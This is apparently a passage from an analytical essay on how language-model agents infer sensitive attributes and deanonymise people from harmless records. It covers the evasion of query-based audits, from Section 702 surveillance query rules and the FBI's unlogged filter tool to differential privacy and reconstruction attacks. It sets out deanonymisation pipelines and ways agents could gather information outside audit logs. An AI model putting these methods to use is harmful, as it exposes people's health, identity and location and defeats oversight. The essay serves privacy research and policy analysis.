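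In one example, a commuter complains about always getting stuck waiting for a "hook turn" at a junction. GPT-4 inferred that the commuter was in Melbourne, where drivers make that manoeuvre. It needed only this comment and outside knowledge, and retrieving the comment would look innocent in any log. A reviewer auditing for leaked locations would have to know about hook turns to list the comment as protected data.

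The 85.5% figure covers only attributes that a human labeller had worked out. It measures how often the model agreed with the labeller, but not how often it makes something up when the text contains no clue.

Other inferences combine many comments. In *GraphProfiler*, Khan, He and colleagues (2026) turned each user's comments into a network of linked facts so that a reviewer could trace every guess to the comments it cited. They tested this with GPT-4o, another older model, on 208 Reddit users with 93,591 comments in total, after removing comments that directly stated the author's age or sex. The system guessed age and sex correctly 84.6% of the time. A typical guess cited about 3% of the user's comments, or 12 to 14 comments for a user with the average of 450.

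Khan and colleagues then took 30 users whose attributes the system had guessed correctly, deleted the cited comments, rebuilt the network and had the system guess again. It was still right 73.3% of the time, compared with 88.3% when they deleted the same number of comments at random. The cited comments therefore helped the system guess, but it could usually infer the same attributes from other comments.

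As with the roster and the parking request, a test that removes one record at a time will rarely find a record that the answer depended on. The separate retrievals wouldn't look suspicious either, because the clues are remarks about things like rent, part-time work and university deadlines.

### Matching two records of one person

A company might remove the names from its texts before letting an agent read them. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested how much protection this gives in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*. They took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, had a model summarise each user's posts, and removed names, handles and web links. An agent with web search then tried to identify each user. It named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly and mostly abstained on the rest, at a cost of $1 to $4 per profile. Lermen and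 colleagues acknowledge that people who link their accounts publicly are probably easier to find than people who are hiding.

In a larger test, researchers tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to accounts in a pool of about 89,000 from Hacker News. A model summarised each account, a search by embedding picked the 100 nearest candidates, and other models chose among these and rated their confidence. With the confidence threshold set so that 99% of matches were right, the method found 45.1% of the people. Search by embedding alone found 4.4%, and an older method that compared lists of skills, employers and cities found 0.1%.

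They also matched Reddit users across film forums, using only their opinions of films. With 90% of matches correct, the method found 3.1% of the users who had discussed one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had discussed ten or more. The inference clearly rests on many weak clues. A check on single queries would allow the agent to retrieve an opinion of a horror film. A running count of the entries the agent has read about each person, like the aggregation limits in multilevel databases, would be more useful.

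Lermen and colleagues doubt that model providers can block such attacks, because summarising, searching and ranking are also ordinary office tasks. A reviewer with a saved record of the agent's prompts may do better than a provider's filter, because at some point the agent has to ask a model whether two profiles belong to the same person, and that question is hard to mistake for routine work.

### Harmless tables held by different agents

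In *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025) built 119 scenarios in which several agents each hold one harmless table. In their example, one table gives customers' names, another their purchases, and a third the health conditions in insurance claims. An attacking agent that questions all three holders can work out that John, who has no diagnosed heart condition, has bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test and is probably worried about his heart.

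Most of this inference is matching customer numbers, which needs little outside knowledge. The old method of searching for second paths between tables could have found the link from names to medical purchases before anyone asked a question. Auditing each logged answer separately would reveal nothing, because Patil and colleagues designed each table to be harmless on its own.

With only an instruction to reason step by step, the agents holding the tables stopped the attacker in 31.1% of the sensitive cases when running Qwen3-32B and 34.1% when running Gemini 2.5 Pro. Harmless requests failed at exactly the same rates, so these agents were apparently not distinguishing attacks from harmless requests. Agents running GPT-5 stopped the attacker in 70.5% of the sensitive cases, while 36.4% of the harmless requests failed.

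Giving the agents a record of past queries had mixed effects. GPT-5 with a list of sensitive combinations blocked 75.9% of the sensitive cases, and adding the query history raised this to 92.1%. For Qwen3-32B, the same addition lowered the rate from 35.8% to 29.8%. *SAFENLIDB* (2025) also reports that, in tests on database tables, smaller models often missed leaks that built up over several queries and judged by superficial features of the question or the SQL. A complete query history is therefore not much use to a reviewer, human or model, who can't work out what the queries reveal together.

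The best compromise was to pool the agents' histories and let any one of them veto an answer. This blocked 86% to 90% of the sensitive cases, and harmless requests succeeded slightly more often than under plain step-by-step reasoning. When each agent tried to guess what the questioner was after, the agents blocked 89% to 97% of the sensitive cases, but only 53% to 62% of harmless requests succeeded. In every test the attacker started with a correct plan, so a real attacker might do worse. The data were invented, and current models are stronger at both attack and defense.

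### Clues in outgoing messages

Whoever draws the inference may never query the database. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested assistants running current models. Each assistant had a memory of facts about an invented person, including three records that pointed to a sensitive attribute such as diabetes, pregnancy or financial distress. The assistant had to answer a routine message, such as one about a hotel booking. A second model then guessed the attribute from only the message and the reply.

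When instructed to protect privacy, GPT-6.1 Sol, Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash stated the attribute in fewer than 1% of cases. But the reader's top three guesses included it in 25.2%, 16.2% and 16.3% of cases respectively. These figures exclude lucky guesses, because Huang and colleagues subtracted how often the reader named the same attribute when the assistant's memory contained no such records. They sampled five replies per case and counted a leak if any revealed the attribute, so the risk from a single reply is lower.

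The clues included requests for low-sodium meals and for a fridge to store medicine. A reader who knows what such requests usually mean may be able to infer a medical condition from just one. A search of the assistant's outgoing messages for "diabetes" would find nothing, and the hotel ran no queries, so it does not appear in any query log.

An agent's queries can also reveal secrets. *MosaicLeaks* (2026) has 1,001 research questions that an agent can answer only by alternating between a company's private documents and the web. An observer sees only the web searches and tries to infer what the private documents contain. Any one search may be uninformative, but together the searches can reveal what the company is working on. The company's own audit log can reveal this too, so it needs protection just as the data does.

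### Wrong guesses about rare conditions

Eve requests no added salt in her canteen order. Huang and colleagues list that request among the clues for high blood pressure, which is far more common than kidney failure. A model that infers from such an order alone that someone is on dialysis will usually be wrong, even with extensive knowledge of kidney disease.

Suppose a company with 5,000 employees uses a model to read everyone's texts and flag those who appear to be on dialysis. The model flags 80% of the employees who are on dialysis and 1% of those who aren't. If 5 employees are on dialysis, it flags 4 of them and about 50 of the other 4,995, so about 50 of the 54 people on the list are not on dialysis.

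In general, if a share p of people have the trait, the model catches a share s of them, and it wrongly flags a share f of everybody else, then

share of flags that are wrong = f(1 − p) / (f(1 − p) + sp)

With s = 80% and f = 1%, the result depends heavily on how common the trait is:

| Employees with the trait | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
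| 5 of 5,000 | 4 | 50 | 93% |
| 50 of 5,000 | 40 | 50 | 55% |
| 500 of 5,000 | 400 | 45 | 10% |

Overall accuracy can be high even when most flags are wrong. In the first row, the model classifies 99% of employees correctly, but a model that never flagged anyone would classify 99.9% correctly. For at least half of its flags to be correct, the model could wrongly flag no more than 4 of the 4,995 employees who should not be flagged. Asking more questions multiplies the errors. If the model answered 40 questions about each of 5,000 employees and got 1% of the answers wrong, it would produce 2,000 false statements.

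Lermen and colleagues do a similar calculation for matching accounts, where the rare event is a person having a second account to find. They estimate that if only one person in 10,000 has one, their method could still find about 9% of those people with 90% of its matches correct. That estimate is fragile because it requires no more than about one false match per million people without a second account, and the test included only 5,000 such people. The method must have made no false matches among them, or the estimate would have been far lower. But if its false-match rate were really one in 5,000, it would still have had more than a one-in-three chance of making none in the test, and about 96% of its matches would be wrong at the same one-in-10,000 frequency.

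Accuracy varies even for common traits. *Evaluating Personal Information Output from Conversational Interactions in Generative AI Systems* (2026) scored what GPT-5.2 inferred about people from their conversations. High scores made up 45% of the results for family composition and 67% for current residence. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025) reports that its system inferred an average of 86 attributes per Reddit user. At the lowest accuracy it reports, 85%, about 13 of those attributes would be false.

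Query auditing was not designed to find false conclusions. If an agent wrongly tells a manager that Dev has kidney disease, an audit for leaks of Dev's medical data would correctly find none. A reviewer can find such an error only in a record of what the agent concluded.

### When the model adds little

Some high scores may come from memory. In *Man vs the machine* (2023), GPT-3.5 had to identify 20 celebrities from 1,080 anonymised descriptions. Its training data presumably included text about all of them, so success would be weak evidence that it could identify employees whom nobody has written about.

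Staab and colleagues tested whether models had memorized the comments by giving them the first part of 720 of the longer ones and asking them to continue. Apart from some jokes, web addresses and other widely copied passages, the models did not reproduce the originals. Lermen and colleagues suspect that Hacker News and Reddit are in most models' training data and that LinkedIn profiles are not. They point out that more reasoning raised the share of film fans found at 99% precision from 1.4% to 2.8%, which memory alone wouldn't explain.

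*Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026) tests models trained on clinical notes by comparing patients whose notes were in the training data with similar patients whose notes were not. If a model names a sensitive diagnosis equally often for both groups, it is probably guessing from details such as age and sex. A higher rate for the first group points to memorised records. Whether a model is guessing or has memorised the diagnosis matters to an auditor, because a memorised diagnosis will not appear in any log of what the model retrieved.

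Evidence on health records is mixed. In *Paradox of De-identification*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that the US Safe Harbor rule, under which hospitals remove a fixed list of identifiers from patients' notes, does not account for how the remaining details correlate with the patient's identity. But *The Text Beside the Image* (2026) tested attacks on redacted German clinical letters with restricted access, and a trained attack picked the right person out of 207 in only 0.71% of cases, statistically no better than guessing. Another of its attacks scored highest on a widely copied collection of texts but only at chance on the German letters, which memorised training data could help explain. Lermen and colleagues also cite earlier work in which the best models did well at identifying people from Wikipedia text but struggled with anonymised court decisions.

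Older methods can match a language model at drawing inferences from tables. Staab and colleagues had GPT-4 predict one column of New York census records from the others. For place of birth, income and sex, it came close to but did not beat a conventional statistical model trained on about 100,000 of the records. GPT-4's advantage was that it needed no training examples. Anyone with such records and ordinary software could draw the same inferences, so denying AI agents access to the table would not prevent those inferences.

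Drawing inferences from free text doesn't always require an elaborate system. *Hidden Signals in Language* (2026) inferred sensitive traits from Reddit comments with relatively simple machine-learning models. In Khan and colleagues' test on 208 Reddit users, a language model given a user's comments in a single prompt was right 92.1% of the time, compared with 84.6% for their own system. A multi-step agent was right only 57.0% of the time, largely because it failed to finish on long histories.

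### Finding the revealing text first

A company that has used a model to test what its texts reveal can rewrite the revealing ones before an agent reads them. Conventional anonymisation software is a weak substitute. Staab and colleagues ran a commercial tool over their Reddit comments to remove every place name, organisation, date and number it could detect. GPT-4's accuracy at inferring location fell only from about 86% to 55%. Across the attributes they tested, accuracy fell from 85.0% to 43.9% where the text had more or less stated the answer, but only from 69.2% to 61.5% where the labellers had found the inference hardest.

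A language model can look for identifying details that anonymisation software misses. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026) reports that a model with a prompt written for a particular institution found patient identifiers that were missing even from the reference answers used to grade such software. Khan and colleagues' system cites the comments behind each guess, so an editor can start with 3% of a user's history instead of all of it. Their deletion test shows that one round of editing is unlikely to be enough, so the editor has to rewrite the cited comments, run the inference again and repeat until the guesses are wrong.

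*Conformal Privacy Auditing* (2026) proposes a test for whether a text is safe to release. A simulated attacker reads each document and produces a list of patients that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. If the list has only three names, the hospital withholds the document or redacts more of it. Ontario's privacy commissioner has used a risk threshold of 0.09, which would mean a list of at least 12 equally likely patients. The guarantee does not cover attackers stronger than the simulated one.

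The harder problem is removing revealing details while keeping a text useful. *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (2026) removes only details that the task doesn't need, and measures how well a model can infer personal attributes before and after. In Eve's case, the parking office needs to know the time and the bay but not that a relative is collecting her, so the company can delete that part. The canteen, however, needs to know which foods to leave out of her lunch, so the company has to keep that detail.

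## What counts as a query under Section 702 surveillance law

Unlike a company that can rewrite its parking requests before an agent reads them, an intelligence agency can't rewrite the email it intercepts, so the United States relies on rules about how its agencies may search what they have collected. These rules are probably the best-documented example of a system built on logged queries, and much of the argument about them concerns which actions count as a query.

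Congress passed Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 2008. It lets the government compel internet and phone companies, without a warrant, to hand over the messages of foreigners abroad. The government may not use it to target US persons, meaning citizens, permanent residents, and certain American groups and companies. Once a year, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves the procedures by which agencies choose targets, limit what they keep about Americans, and search the data, but it doesn't approve individual targets. Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* puts the number of targets in 2025 at close to 350,000.

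The data also include the messages of anyone who writes to a target. Lawyers call this incidental collection. The National Security Agency (NSA), which chooses the targets, has refused to estimate how many Americans' messages it holds. Appeals courts have generally accepted the collection, so the legal dispute is mostly about later searches of the data.

Suppose a foreign engineer is a surveillance target and has exchanged forty emails with Lena, an American living in Ohio. Those emails are now in a government database with millions of others.

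### What the rules require of an analyst

The statute defines a query as "the use of one or more terms to retrieve" the contents of, or other data about, Americans' communications collected under Section 702. The definition covers only "unminimized" data, meaning data from which the agency hasn't yet removed or masked irrelevant information about Americans. A 2026 note in the Texas Law Review, *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, compares a query to using the search function in a word processor.

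*Querying Procedures Used by the National Security Agency* (2024) sets three general conditions for a query. The person conducting it must be looking for foreign intelligence, must have specific facts that make finding it reasonably likely, and must tailor the query so that it doesn't retrieve other information unnecessarily.

Further duties apply when a search term is reasonably likely to identify a specific US person. Lena's email address is such a term. The NSA gives the example of "Ford Crown Victoria", which doesn't qualify unless it is combined with something like a licence plate number. To search the contents of messages for Lena's address, an analyst must first give the agency's lawyers a statement of facts and get their approval, which lasts at most a year. A search of metadata, such as who contacted whom, needs the statement but not the approval. The NSA must keep a record of the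 term, the date, the user and the statement for at least five years. For content searches, the record must also include the approving lawyer and the length of the approval.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *2025 Section 702 Certification ABC Memorandum Opinion* (2025) summarises similar rules at the other agencies. An FBI agent must write down the factual basis before searching for an American. The agent must also get a supervisor's or lawyer's approval first, unless there is a threat of death or serious injury. The CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center require a statement of facts. The Justice Department then reviews every such query by the FBI, the NSA and the CIA.

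This record is much better than the one an office database keeps by default, because it includes a reason and often the name of someone who accepted it. The court has used such records to see where queries go wrong. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re DNI/AG 702(h) Certification 2024-A and Its Predecessor Certifications* reports that improper FBI queries kept recurring in the same contexts, such as vetting human sources and criminal investigations with no foreign connection. However, the record needn't include the messages the query returned or what the analyst concluded from them. The NSA's procedures also require a record only for terms that identify Americans, so a search for the engineer's address needn't leave one, even though it returns all forty of Lena's emails.

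### Machine work that isn't a query

In 2023 the NSA removed a large class of machine work from its definition of a query. Its procedures now exclude "processing", which covers putting raw data into intelligible form and any machine-initiated action "designed to identify, curate, label, or organize such information". An action doesn't count as processing if it shows information to a human for inspection, or if, without human inspection, it produces information and "makes affirmative use" of it for investigation, intelligence analysis or prevention. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* points out that the statute contains no such exclusion, so the NSA's version creates room for intelligence analysis outside the limits Congress set.

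The surveillance court approved the change that April. According to the note, the court began with the word "retrieve" in the statute and treated everything from the search term to the retrieval as a single action. A program that labels messages but never returns any therefore hasn't carried out a query. The court also reasoned that the query rules protect Americans' privacy, and that making data searchable hardly affects privacy because the data stay inert until somebody retrieves them and inspects or uses them.

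It reasoned the same way about a classified NSA system that automatically creates smaller datasets from a larger pool. Analysts still had to submit an ordinary query to see anything in the smaller datasets, which were also less likely to contain information about Americans.

The court doubted that a simpler test, whether a human has looked at the data, would be enough, though it acknowledged that Congress had concentrated on human inspection. Its example was an algorithm that puts an American on a no-fly list without any employee reading a message. That person can't board a plane, whether a human or a machine read their email. The second exception in the NSA's definition covers such cases.

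Applied literally to the invented case, the NSA's procedures seem to give these results:

| Action | Query? | Extra duties for US persons? |
|---|---|---|
| An analyst searches for Lena's email address | yes | yes |
| An analyst searches for the engineer's address and gets all forty emails | yes | no |
| The analyst sorts the forty emails by date | no | no |
| A program labels every stored message by topic | no | no |
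| An analyst retrieves every message labelled "export fraud" | yes | no, unless the label identifies someone |
| A program puts Lena on a watch list because of the labels | possibly | unclear |

The fifth row would concern me most if a language model had written the label. A model might infer from forty dull emails that Lena is helping the engineer evade export controls, much as an office agent might infer that Eve is on dialysis. The label would state that conclusion, but nobody would have had to justify it. An analyst who later searches for the label hasn't entered a term that identifies Lena. The analyst needs a foreign-intelligence purpose and some facts to support the search, but a query that meets those requirements is proper even if the model was wrong about her.

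### The CIA's tool and what is known about AI

In April 2024 the court extended its reasoning to a CIA tool that processes Section 702 data as they arrive. An analyst can switch the tool on when submitting a query, and it returns only information related to the query's terms. The CIA's procedures have no exclusion for processing, but the court approved the tool because it retrieves nothing until an analyst submits a query that complies with the rules. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's summary of the opinion (ODNI, 2024) describes a more efficient way of processing the data that "does not involve a query". According to the opinion, the tool helps staff review large volumes of information, but the details of how it works are redacted.

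The public therefore doesn't know whether the tool contains a language model. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* speculates that it resembles a modern search engine, which uses a language model to index documents by meaning before anyone searches. The tool also processes data before a search, and the press has reported that intelligence agencies are investing heavily in language models. But an ordinary keyword index is also built in advance, so the published description fits older technology equally well.

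There is stronger evidence that US security agencies use language models at all. The note cites reports that Anthropic's Claude models have clearance to handle classified information, that the military used them in the January 2026 operation that captured Nicolás Maduro, and that they have been important in choosing targets in Iran. None of those reports describes a model being used in a Section 702 database. According to Just Security, Congress hasn't addressed AI in the Section 702 programme, and if the court has, its analysis is classified.

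### The FBI's filter

The clearest failure of the logging rules involved software much simpler than an AI agent. In August 2024, Justice Department overseers learned that the FBI had a tool called the Advanced Filter Function. According to Nextgov/FCW's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026), a user could pick an FBI case number or a "facility" (roughly, an account or phone line) from a menu or search bar, then review the communications of people in contact with foreign targets.

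Sorting the results of a query isn't itself a query. The FBI (2024) procedures exclude sorting "based upon the attributes of the information retrieved", and a footnote gives date and time as examples, but the exclusion covers only information that an earlier query has already returned to the user. An FBI agent who has Lena's forty emails on screen may put them in order without writing another justification. The Justice Department found that the filter went beyond sorting, because choosing a person from the menu ran new queries on the raw data.

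The Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026), a briefing from a group that campaigns for stricter limits, reports that as a result, the FBI didn't count or audit the searches of Americans' data that its staff made with the filter. The staff also didn't record their reasons or obtain the required approvals. The FBI had switched the filter off by early 2025, but the government still lacked the records to establish whether those searches had followed the rules.

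The gap also affects the official statistics. Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026) reports that the FBI, in a letter to Congress, counted 5,518 searches in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025. The 2024 figure omits an unknown number of searches made with the filter. The Brennan Center argues that the 2025 figure is also incomplete, because the FBI has reportedly been using a similar tool since. That claim rests on press accounts of a classified opinion, so it is less certain. The increase is hard to interpret because some of it may be searches that staff used to make with the filter and that the FBI began to count once the filter was gone.

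Compliance rates have the same problem. If auditors check every logged query and find few violations, that result covers only the actions that the software classified as queries. An agent's tools could easily run queries that are missing from the log. For example, a developer may see a "narrow results" function as part of the display, even though it sends a new request to the database each time the agent calls it.

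### The 2026 ruling and the lapse of the statute

On March 17, 2026, the surveillance court renewed the programme's procedures for another year but objected to filtering tools at the FBI, the NSA and other agencies. The opinion is classified, but The New York Times reported that the agencies must redesign the tools because narrowing results to an American's communications effectively turns a search about a foreign target into a query about a US person. Nextgov/FCW could not independently confirm those details but obtained unclassified government talking points. According to these, the court found that the proposed approach "could present deficiencies" and gave the government until April 16 to appeal or correct the problems.

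If the Times account is right, the ruling could matter a great deal for AI agents. Suppose an agent searches for the engineer's address, loads several thousand messages into its context, and picks out everything Lena wrote. Under the written exclusion, picking out her messages is arguably just sorting what an earlier query returned, and it leaves no new record. An agent that reads in bulk would therefore face fewer requirements than one that searches for Lena by name. Under the reasoning the Times describes, singling out Lena's messages would count as a query about Lena wherever it happened, and an agency would have to log what the model did with the messages as well as how it got them. Outsiders can't tell whether the court meant to go that far. It was ruling on filters with buttons and menus, and a model can attend to one person's messages without taking any separate step that software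 could record.

Congress gave Section 702 an expiry date and had always renewed it, but this year the law expired for the first time. Congress had extended the April deadline to June 12, and then a House vote failed, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Surveillance authority nears historic lapse as House deadlock meets intelligence leadership fight*. Surveillance continues because the law allows collection for as long as the court's yearly authorisation lasts, as McDaniel (2026) explains in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*. That authorisation ends in March 2027, according to The American Prospect (2026). The court approved the query procedures as part of it, so they presumably still apply.

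The government has not yet published the ruling. On October 29, Laperruque (2026) accused it of breaking the law to keep the ruling from the public, in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* Until the ruling is published, people who build search tools for other sensitive databases can't learn much from it.

### Prompts that name nobody

Critics of AI in surveillance argue that language models make the query rules largely irrelevant. According to a version of this argument published in Just Security, the rules for Americans depend on someone typing an identifier, such as a name or an email address, but a model can match on meaning instead. If an analyst asks who is organising a protest, the model can return a person whose name nobody entered and whose messages never contain the word "protest". The model can also write and refine its own search terms.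 On this view, access to the data on all Americans in the database lets a model get around the limits on reaching particular ones.

The argument is strong, but it overstates how narrow the rules are. A plain-language question that retrieves messages still seems to count as a query, so the analyst needs a foreign-intelligence purpose and specific facts. Asking who is organising an ordinary domestic protest should fail the purpose requirement. A US-person term can also be information that identifies someone only in combination with other information, so "the Ohio resident who writes to the engineer every Friday" probably qualifies. And since the court treats the whole chain from term to retrieval as one action, Lena's address is presumably still a US-person term when a model enters it.

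The difficulty is with questions that don't identify an American but whose answers do. "Who is helping the engineer get around export controls?" has an obvious foreign-intelligence purpose. If the answer is Lena, the analyst has learned something about a specific US person without any of the approvals that a search for Lena's address would have required. A model makes it practical to ask this about every target. Applying the extra duties to answers as well as terms would cover such cases, but the rule would be awkward to follow because nobody can get approval to search for Lena before knowing that she is the answer. The agency would have to withhold her name until someone had approved its release.

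Intelligence reports usually replace an American's name with a label such as "USP1", and a reader who wants the name must make a request, which the agency records. Just Security warns that a model given a set of reports can work out who USP1 is without a request or an obvious record. Experiments on matching anonymised forum users to their LinkedIn profiles make this plausible, though nobody has published a test on intelligence reports.

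### Observability as the test

*Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* defends the court's distinction between processing and querying, and tries to give it a firmer basis by testing whether an automated system makes protected information observable. It builds on work by the law professor Orin Kerr, who interprets the Supreme Court's decisions to mean that a privacy intrusion occurs when private information is exposed to human observation. Kerr excludes AI-based queries from his analysis because it is hard to know what happens inside the models.

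The note applies the test to them anyway. It treats the automated system as a closed sphere in which information, labelled or not, affects nobody. Once information leaves the sphere, both the information and the action that moved it out need legal scrutiny. This also covers the no-fly list, since others can observe that a person is on it even if no official read the messages behind the listing. Observability is only a threshold in this account, so an action that meets it deserves scrutiny but may still be reasonable.

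For an AI agent, this improves on counting retrievals. When the planning office's agent answers forty questions from a single retrieval, each answer leaves the sphere and needs checking. The reviewer would also be checking a readable claim about Eve's health.

I find the other half of the test less convincing. It implies that what happens inside the sphere needs no scrutiny of its own, but important decisions may be made there. Suppose a model reads a million people's messages and labels two hundred of those people suspicious, and analysts then look only at those two hundred. Nobody sees the labels until someone retrieves them, but by then the model has already selected whose private lives the analysts will examine. A reviewer who starts at the boundary sees two hundred justified queries and can't tell whether the model chose those people for good reasons. The reviewer also never sees the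 people the model wrongly passed over, which matters if the aim is to catch spies.

The note concludes that current AI probably can't run Section 702 queries by itself, because each query needs a justification based on facts known beforehand, and a model would have to look at the protected data to produce one. The justification requirement looks like a weaker safeguard than this suggests, because an agent could draw the facts from an ordinary case file and write a fluent statement before it opened the database. Just Security raises a related concern about retention, that models could produce foreign-intelligence justifications faster than any official could seriously examine them. The requirement that a person conduct the query may be a stronger safeguard, but an agency could satisfy it by having an analyst click "approve" several hundred times a day.

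### The case for the present rules, and for a warrant

The government defends queries by arguing that they collect nothing. NSA's *U.S. Person Query Terms Explained* says that searching for an American only helps an analyst review messages the agency has already lawfully acquired, and that a foreign target sent, received or otherwise had every one of them. ODNI's *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act* adds that only trained staff may run queries, under court-approved procedures and with significant oversight. The surveillance court broadly agrees. It evaluates queries as part of the whole programme, including the limits on targeting and retention, and doesn't require each query to pass a separate constitutional test.

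The government can learn a lot from a query, even though the query adds nothing to the database, because it may return emails that nobody has read. The defence that a query collects nothing new was more persuasive when the number of staff limited how many messages the agency could read.

A federal appeals court took the opposite view in *United States v. Hasbajrami* in 2019. It held that each search for an American's messages must be tested separately for reasonableness under the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches, but it left open whether a warrant is required. The court was troubled by the scale of the collection, which included almost 250 million emails a year by 2011. In February 2025 a district court ruled in the same case that the government's searches had violated the Fourth Amendment. Its opinion is heavily redacted and doesn't bind other courts. George Croner argued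 in the journal Lawfare that the district court's approach was mistaken.

*Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* also sides with the surveillance court. It argues that a seized phone can reveal nearly everything about its owner, while messages that an American exchanged with foreign targets show only a small part of that person's life. This distinction is fair when a human reads the messages but weaker when a language model does, because models have accurately guessed people's age, income and location from forum comments about other things.

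The Brennan Center wants Congress to require a warrant, or an equivalent order from the surveillance court, before agents read Americans' incidentally collected messages. Its main argument is the record of abuse, which includes searches for protesters, journalists, members of Congress and 19,000 donors to one congressional campaign. The filter episode strengthens that argument, because internal approval failed to restrain searches that the FBI's system didn't classify as searches. Intelligence officials reply that warrants would slow urgent investigations and stop analysts from following hunches.

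A warrant would bring in a judge from outside the agency, which none of the present rules do for a single search. But if a warrant is required only when someone enters a US-person term, a filter that nobody counts as a query, or a question that names no American, would not need a judge's approval, just as it now doesn't need a supervisor's. The Brennan Center's wording is better on this point because it refers to accessing the messages. Congress would still have to decide whether a program that reads and labels all of Lena's emails has accessed them.

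## Differential privacy as a budget on what answers reveal

The Section 702 rules add duties to searches that identify an American, so a question that names nobody can avoid those duties. Differential privacy instead adds random noise to the answers, so that no one person's data can affect them much, and limits how much the answers disclose in total. Cynthia Dwork, one of its inventors, explains in *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis* that it was meant to address the risk that published statistics expose the people they describe, even when an organisation controls who has access to the data, where the data flow and what people use them for.

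### Rebuilding a database from approximate answers

The sum auditor in the five-person company had to stop answering after four exact sums, and those sums still narrowed Ben's figure to three possible values. An alternative is to answer every query approximately.

In *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy*, Dinur and Nissim (2003) studied how much error answers must contain to protect privacy. Their database holds one bit (0 or 1) for each of n people, which could record whether that person has asked for a medical exemption from night shifts. A query names a group, and the answer is the number of 1s in that group, with an error of at most E.

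A reader who can ask about every possible group can search for a list of n bits that fits every answer to within E. The true list fits, so at least one exists, and any list that fits is wrong about at most 4E people. The people wrongly given a 1 form a group whose true count is 0, so the database's answer for that group was at most E. The list's count can be at most E above that answer, so the group has at most 2E members. By the same argument, at most another 2E people are wrongly given a 0. With 5,000 employees and errors of up to 100, the reader gets at least 4,600 bits right.

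Nobody could run that attack on a company of 5,000, which has 2^5,000 possible groups. The second result gives a practical attack for cases where the errors are small compared with √n. A reader needs only about n log² n queries to recover nearly all the bits, and an ordinary computer can do the calculation. For 5,000 employees, √n is about 71 and n log² n is about 360,000, using natural logarithms. Randomly chosen groups work well because they expose mistakes in a candidate list. If the list has 500 wrong bits, its count for a random group is typically off by 11 or more, so answers with smaller errors will rule the list out after enough queries.

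A person would not type 360,000 queries, but an agent sending one every four seconds, the median gap MotherDuck measured, would finish in about 17 days.

*Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice* (2018) reports a successful attack of this kind on Diffix, a working system that added noise to statistical answers. In simulations of a similar system, the size of the dataset had little effect on the attack's success. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) cautions that Dinur and Nissim's theory doesn't mean every database can be uniquely reconstructed. The theory covers yes/no records and errors that never exceed a fixed limit.

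A fixed amount of noise can't protect an unlimited number of answers. *Differential privacy and noisy confidentiality concepts for European population statistics* (2020) points out that constant noise can be enough if the number of published answers is also fixed. A census office can fix that number by deciding on its tables in advance, but a company whose agent writes its own queries has to keep count of the answers.

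### What the guarantee means

Let M be a program that computes an answer with some randomness, and let D and D′ be databases that differ in one person's record. Alvim, Andrés and colleagues (2011), in *Differential Privacy*, give the standard definition. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

The bound holds with the two databases in either order, so changing Eve's record can raise or lower the probability of any output by at most a factor of e^ε. That factor is 1.1 when ε is 0.1, 2.7 when ε is 1, and 148 when ε is 5.

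Suppose a reader knows every record except Eve's and thinks it equally likely that she has or hasn't asked for an exemption. After seeing answers with an ε of 1, the reader can be at most 73% sure either way. An ε of 5 raises that limit to 99.3%, which gives Eve little protection. Alvim and colleagues prove a bound that similarly limits guesses about Ben's sick days. If every number from 0 to 31 is equally likely, the reader's best guess is right 3.1% of the time before seeing any answers and at most 8.1% of the time after seeing answers with an ε of 1.

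The usual way to achieve this for a count is the Laplace mechanism, which adds a random number x, positive or negative, with probability density proportional to e^(−ε|x|). Changing one record moves the true count by at most 1, so the density of any given answer changes by at most a factor of e^ε. The average size of the noise is 1/ε. When ε is 1, 95% of answers fall within 3 of the true count.

A sum needs more noise, because one person can change it by more than 1. If the company caps each person's sick days at 31, the analyst's two totals of 22 and 13 would each carry noise of scale 31. Subtracting them would reveal very little about Ben, but the totals would also be useless to a company of five. In a company of 5,000 employees with 20,000 sick days in total, an error of 31 wouldn't matter.

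### Composition and post-processing

If the database adds fresh noise to each answer, an agent can repeat a question and average the answers. Averaging 16 of them cuts the typical error to about a quarter. The database can prevent this by adding noise once and returning the same answer to every repeat, but it may not detect that a reworded question is a repeat.

Under the composition rule, if k answers have privacy parameters ε₁ to εₖ, the whole set satisfies the guarantee with parameter ε₁ + … + εₖ. This holds even if the agent chooses each query after seeing the earlier answers. *Private Queries with Sigma-Counting* (2025) defines a privacy budget as the largest total ε allowed for a database's answers. With a budget of 1 and an ε of 0.1 per query, the database can answer only ten queries.

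The other important rule is that post-processing, meaning anything a reader does with the answers after their release, doesn't weaken the guarantee. Let f be that processing. Its result falls in some set T exactly when f maps the released answer into T. The inequality already covers the set of answers that f maps into T, so the result has the same guarantee as the answer. This holds whether f is a subtraction or a language model that has read every roster in the company, as long as f doesn't go back to the protected data.

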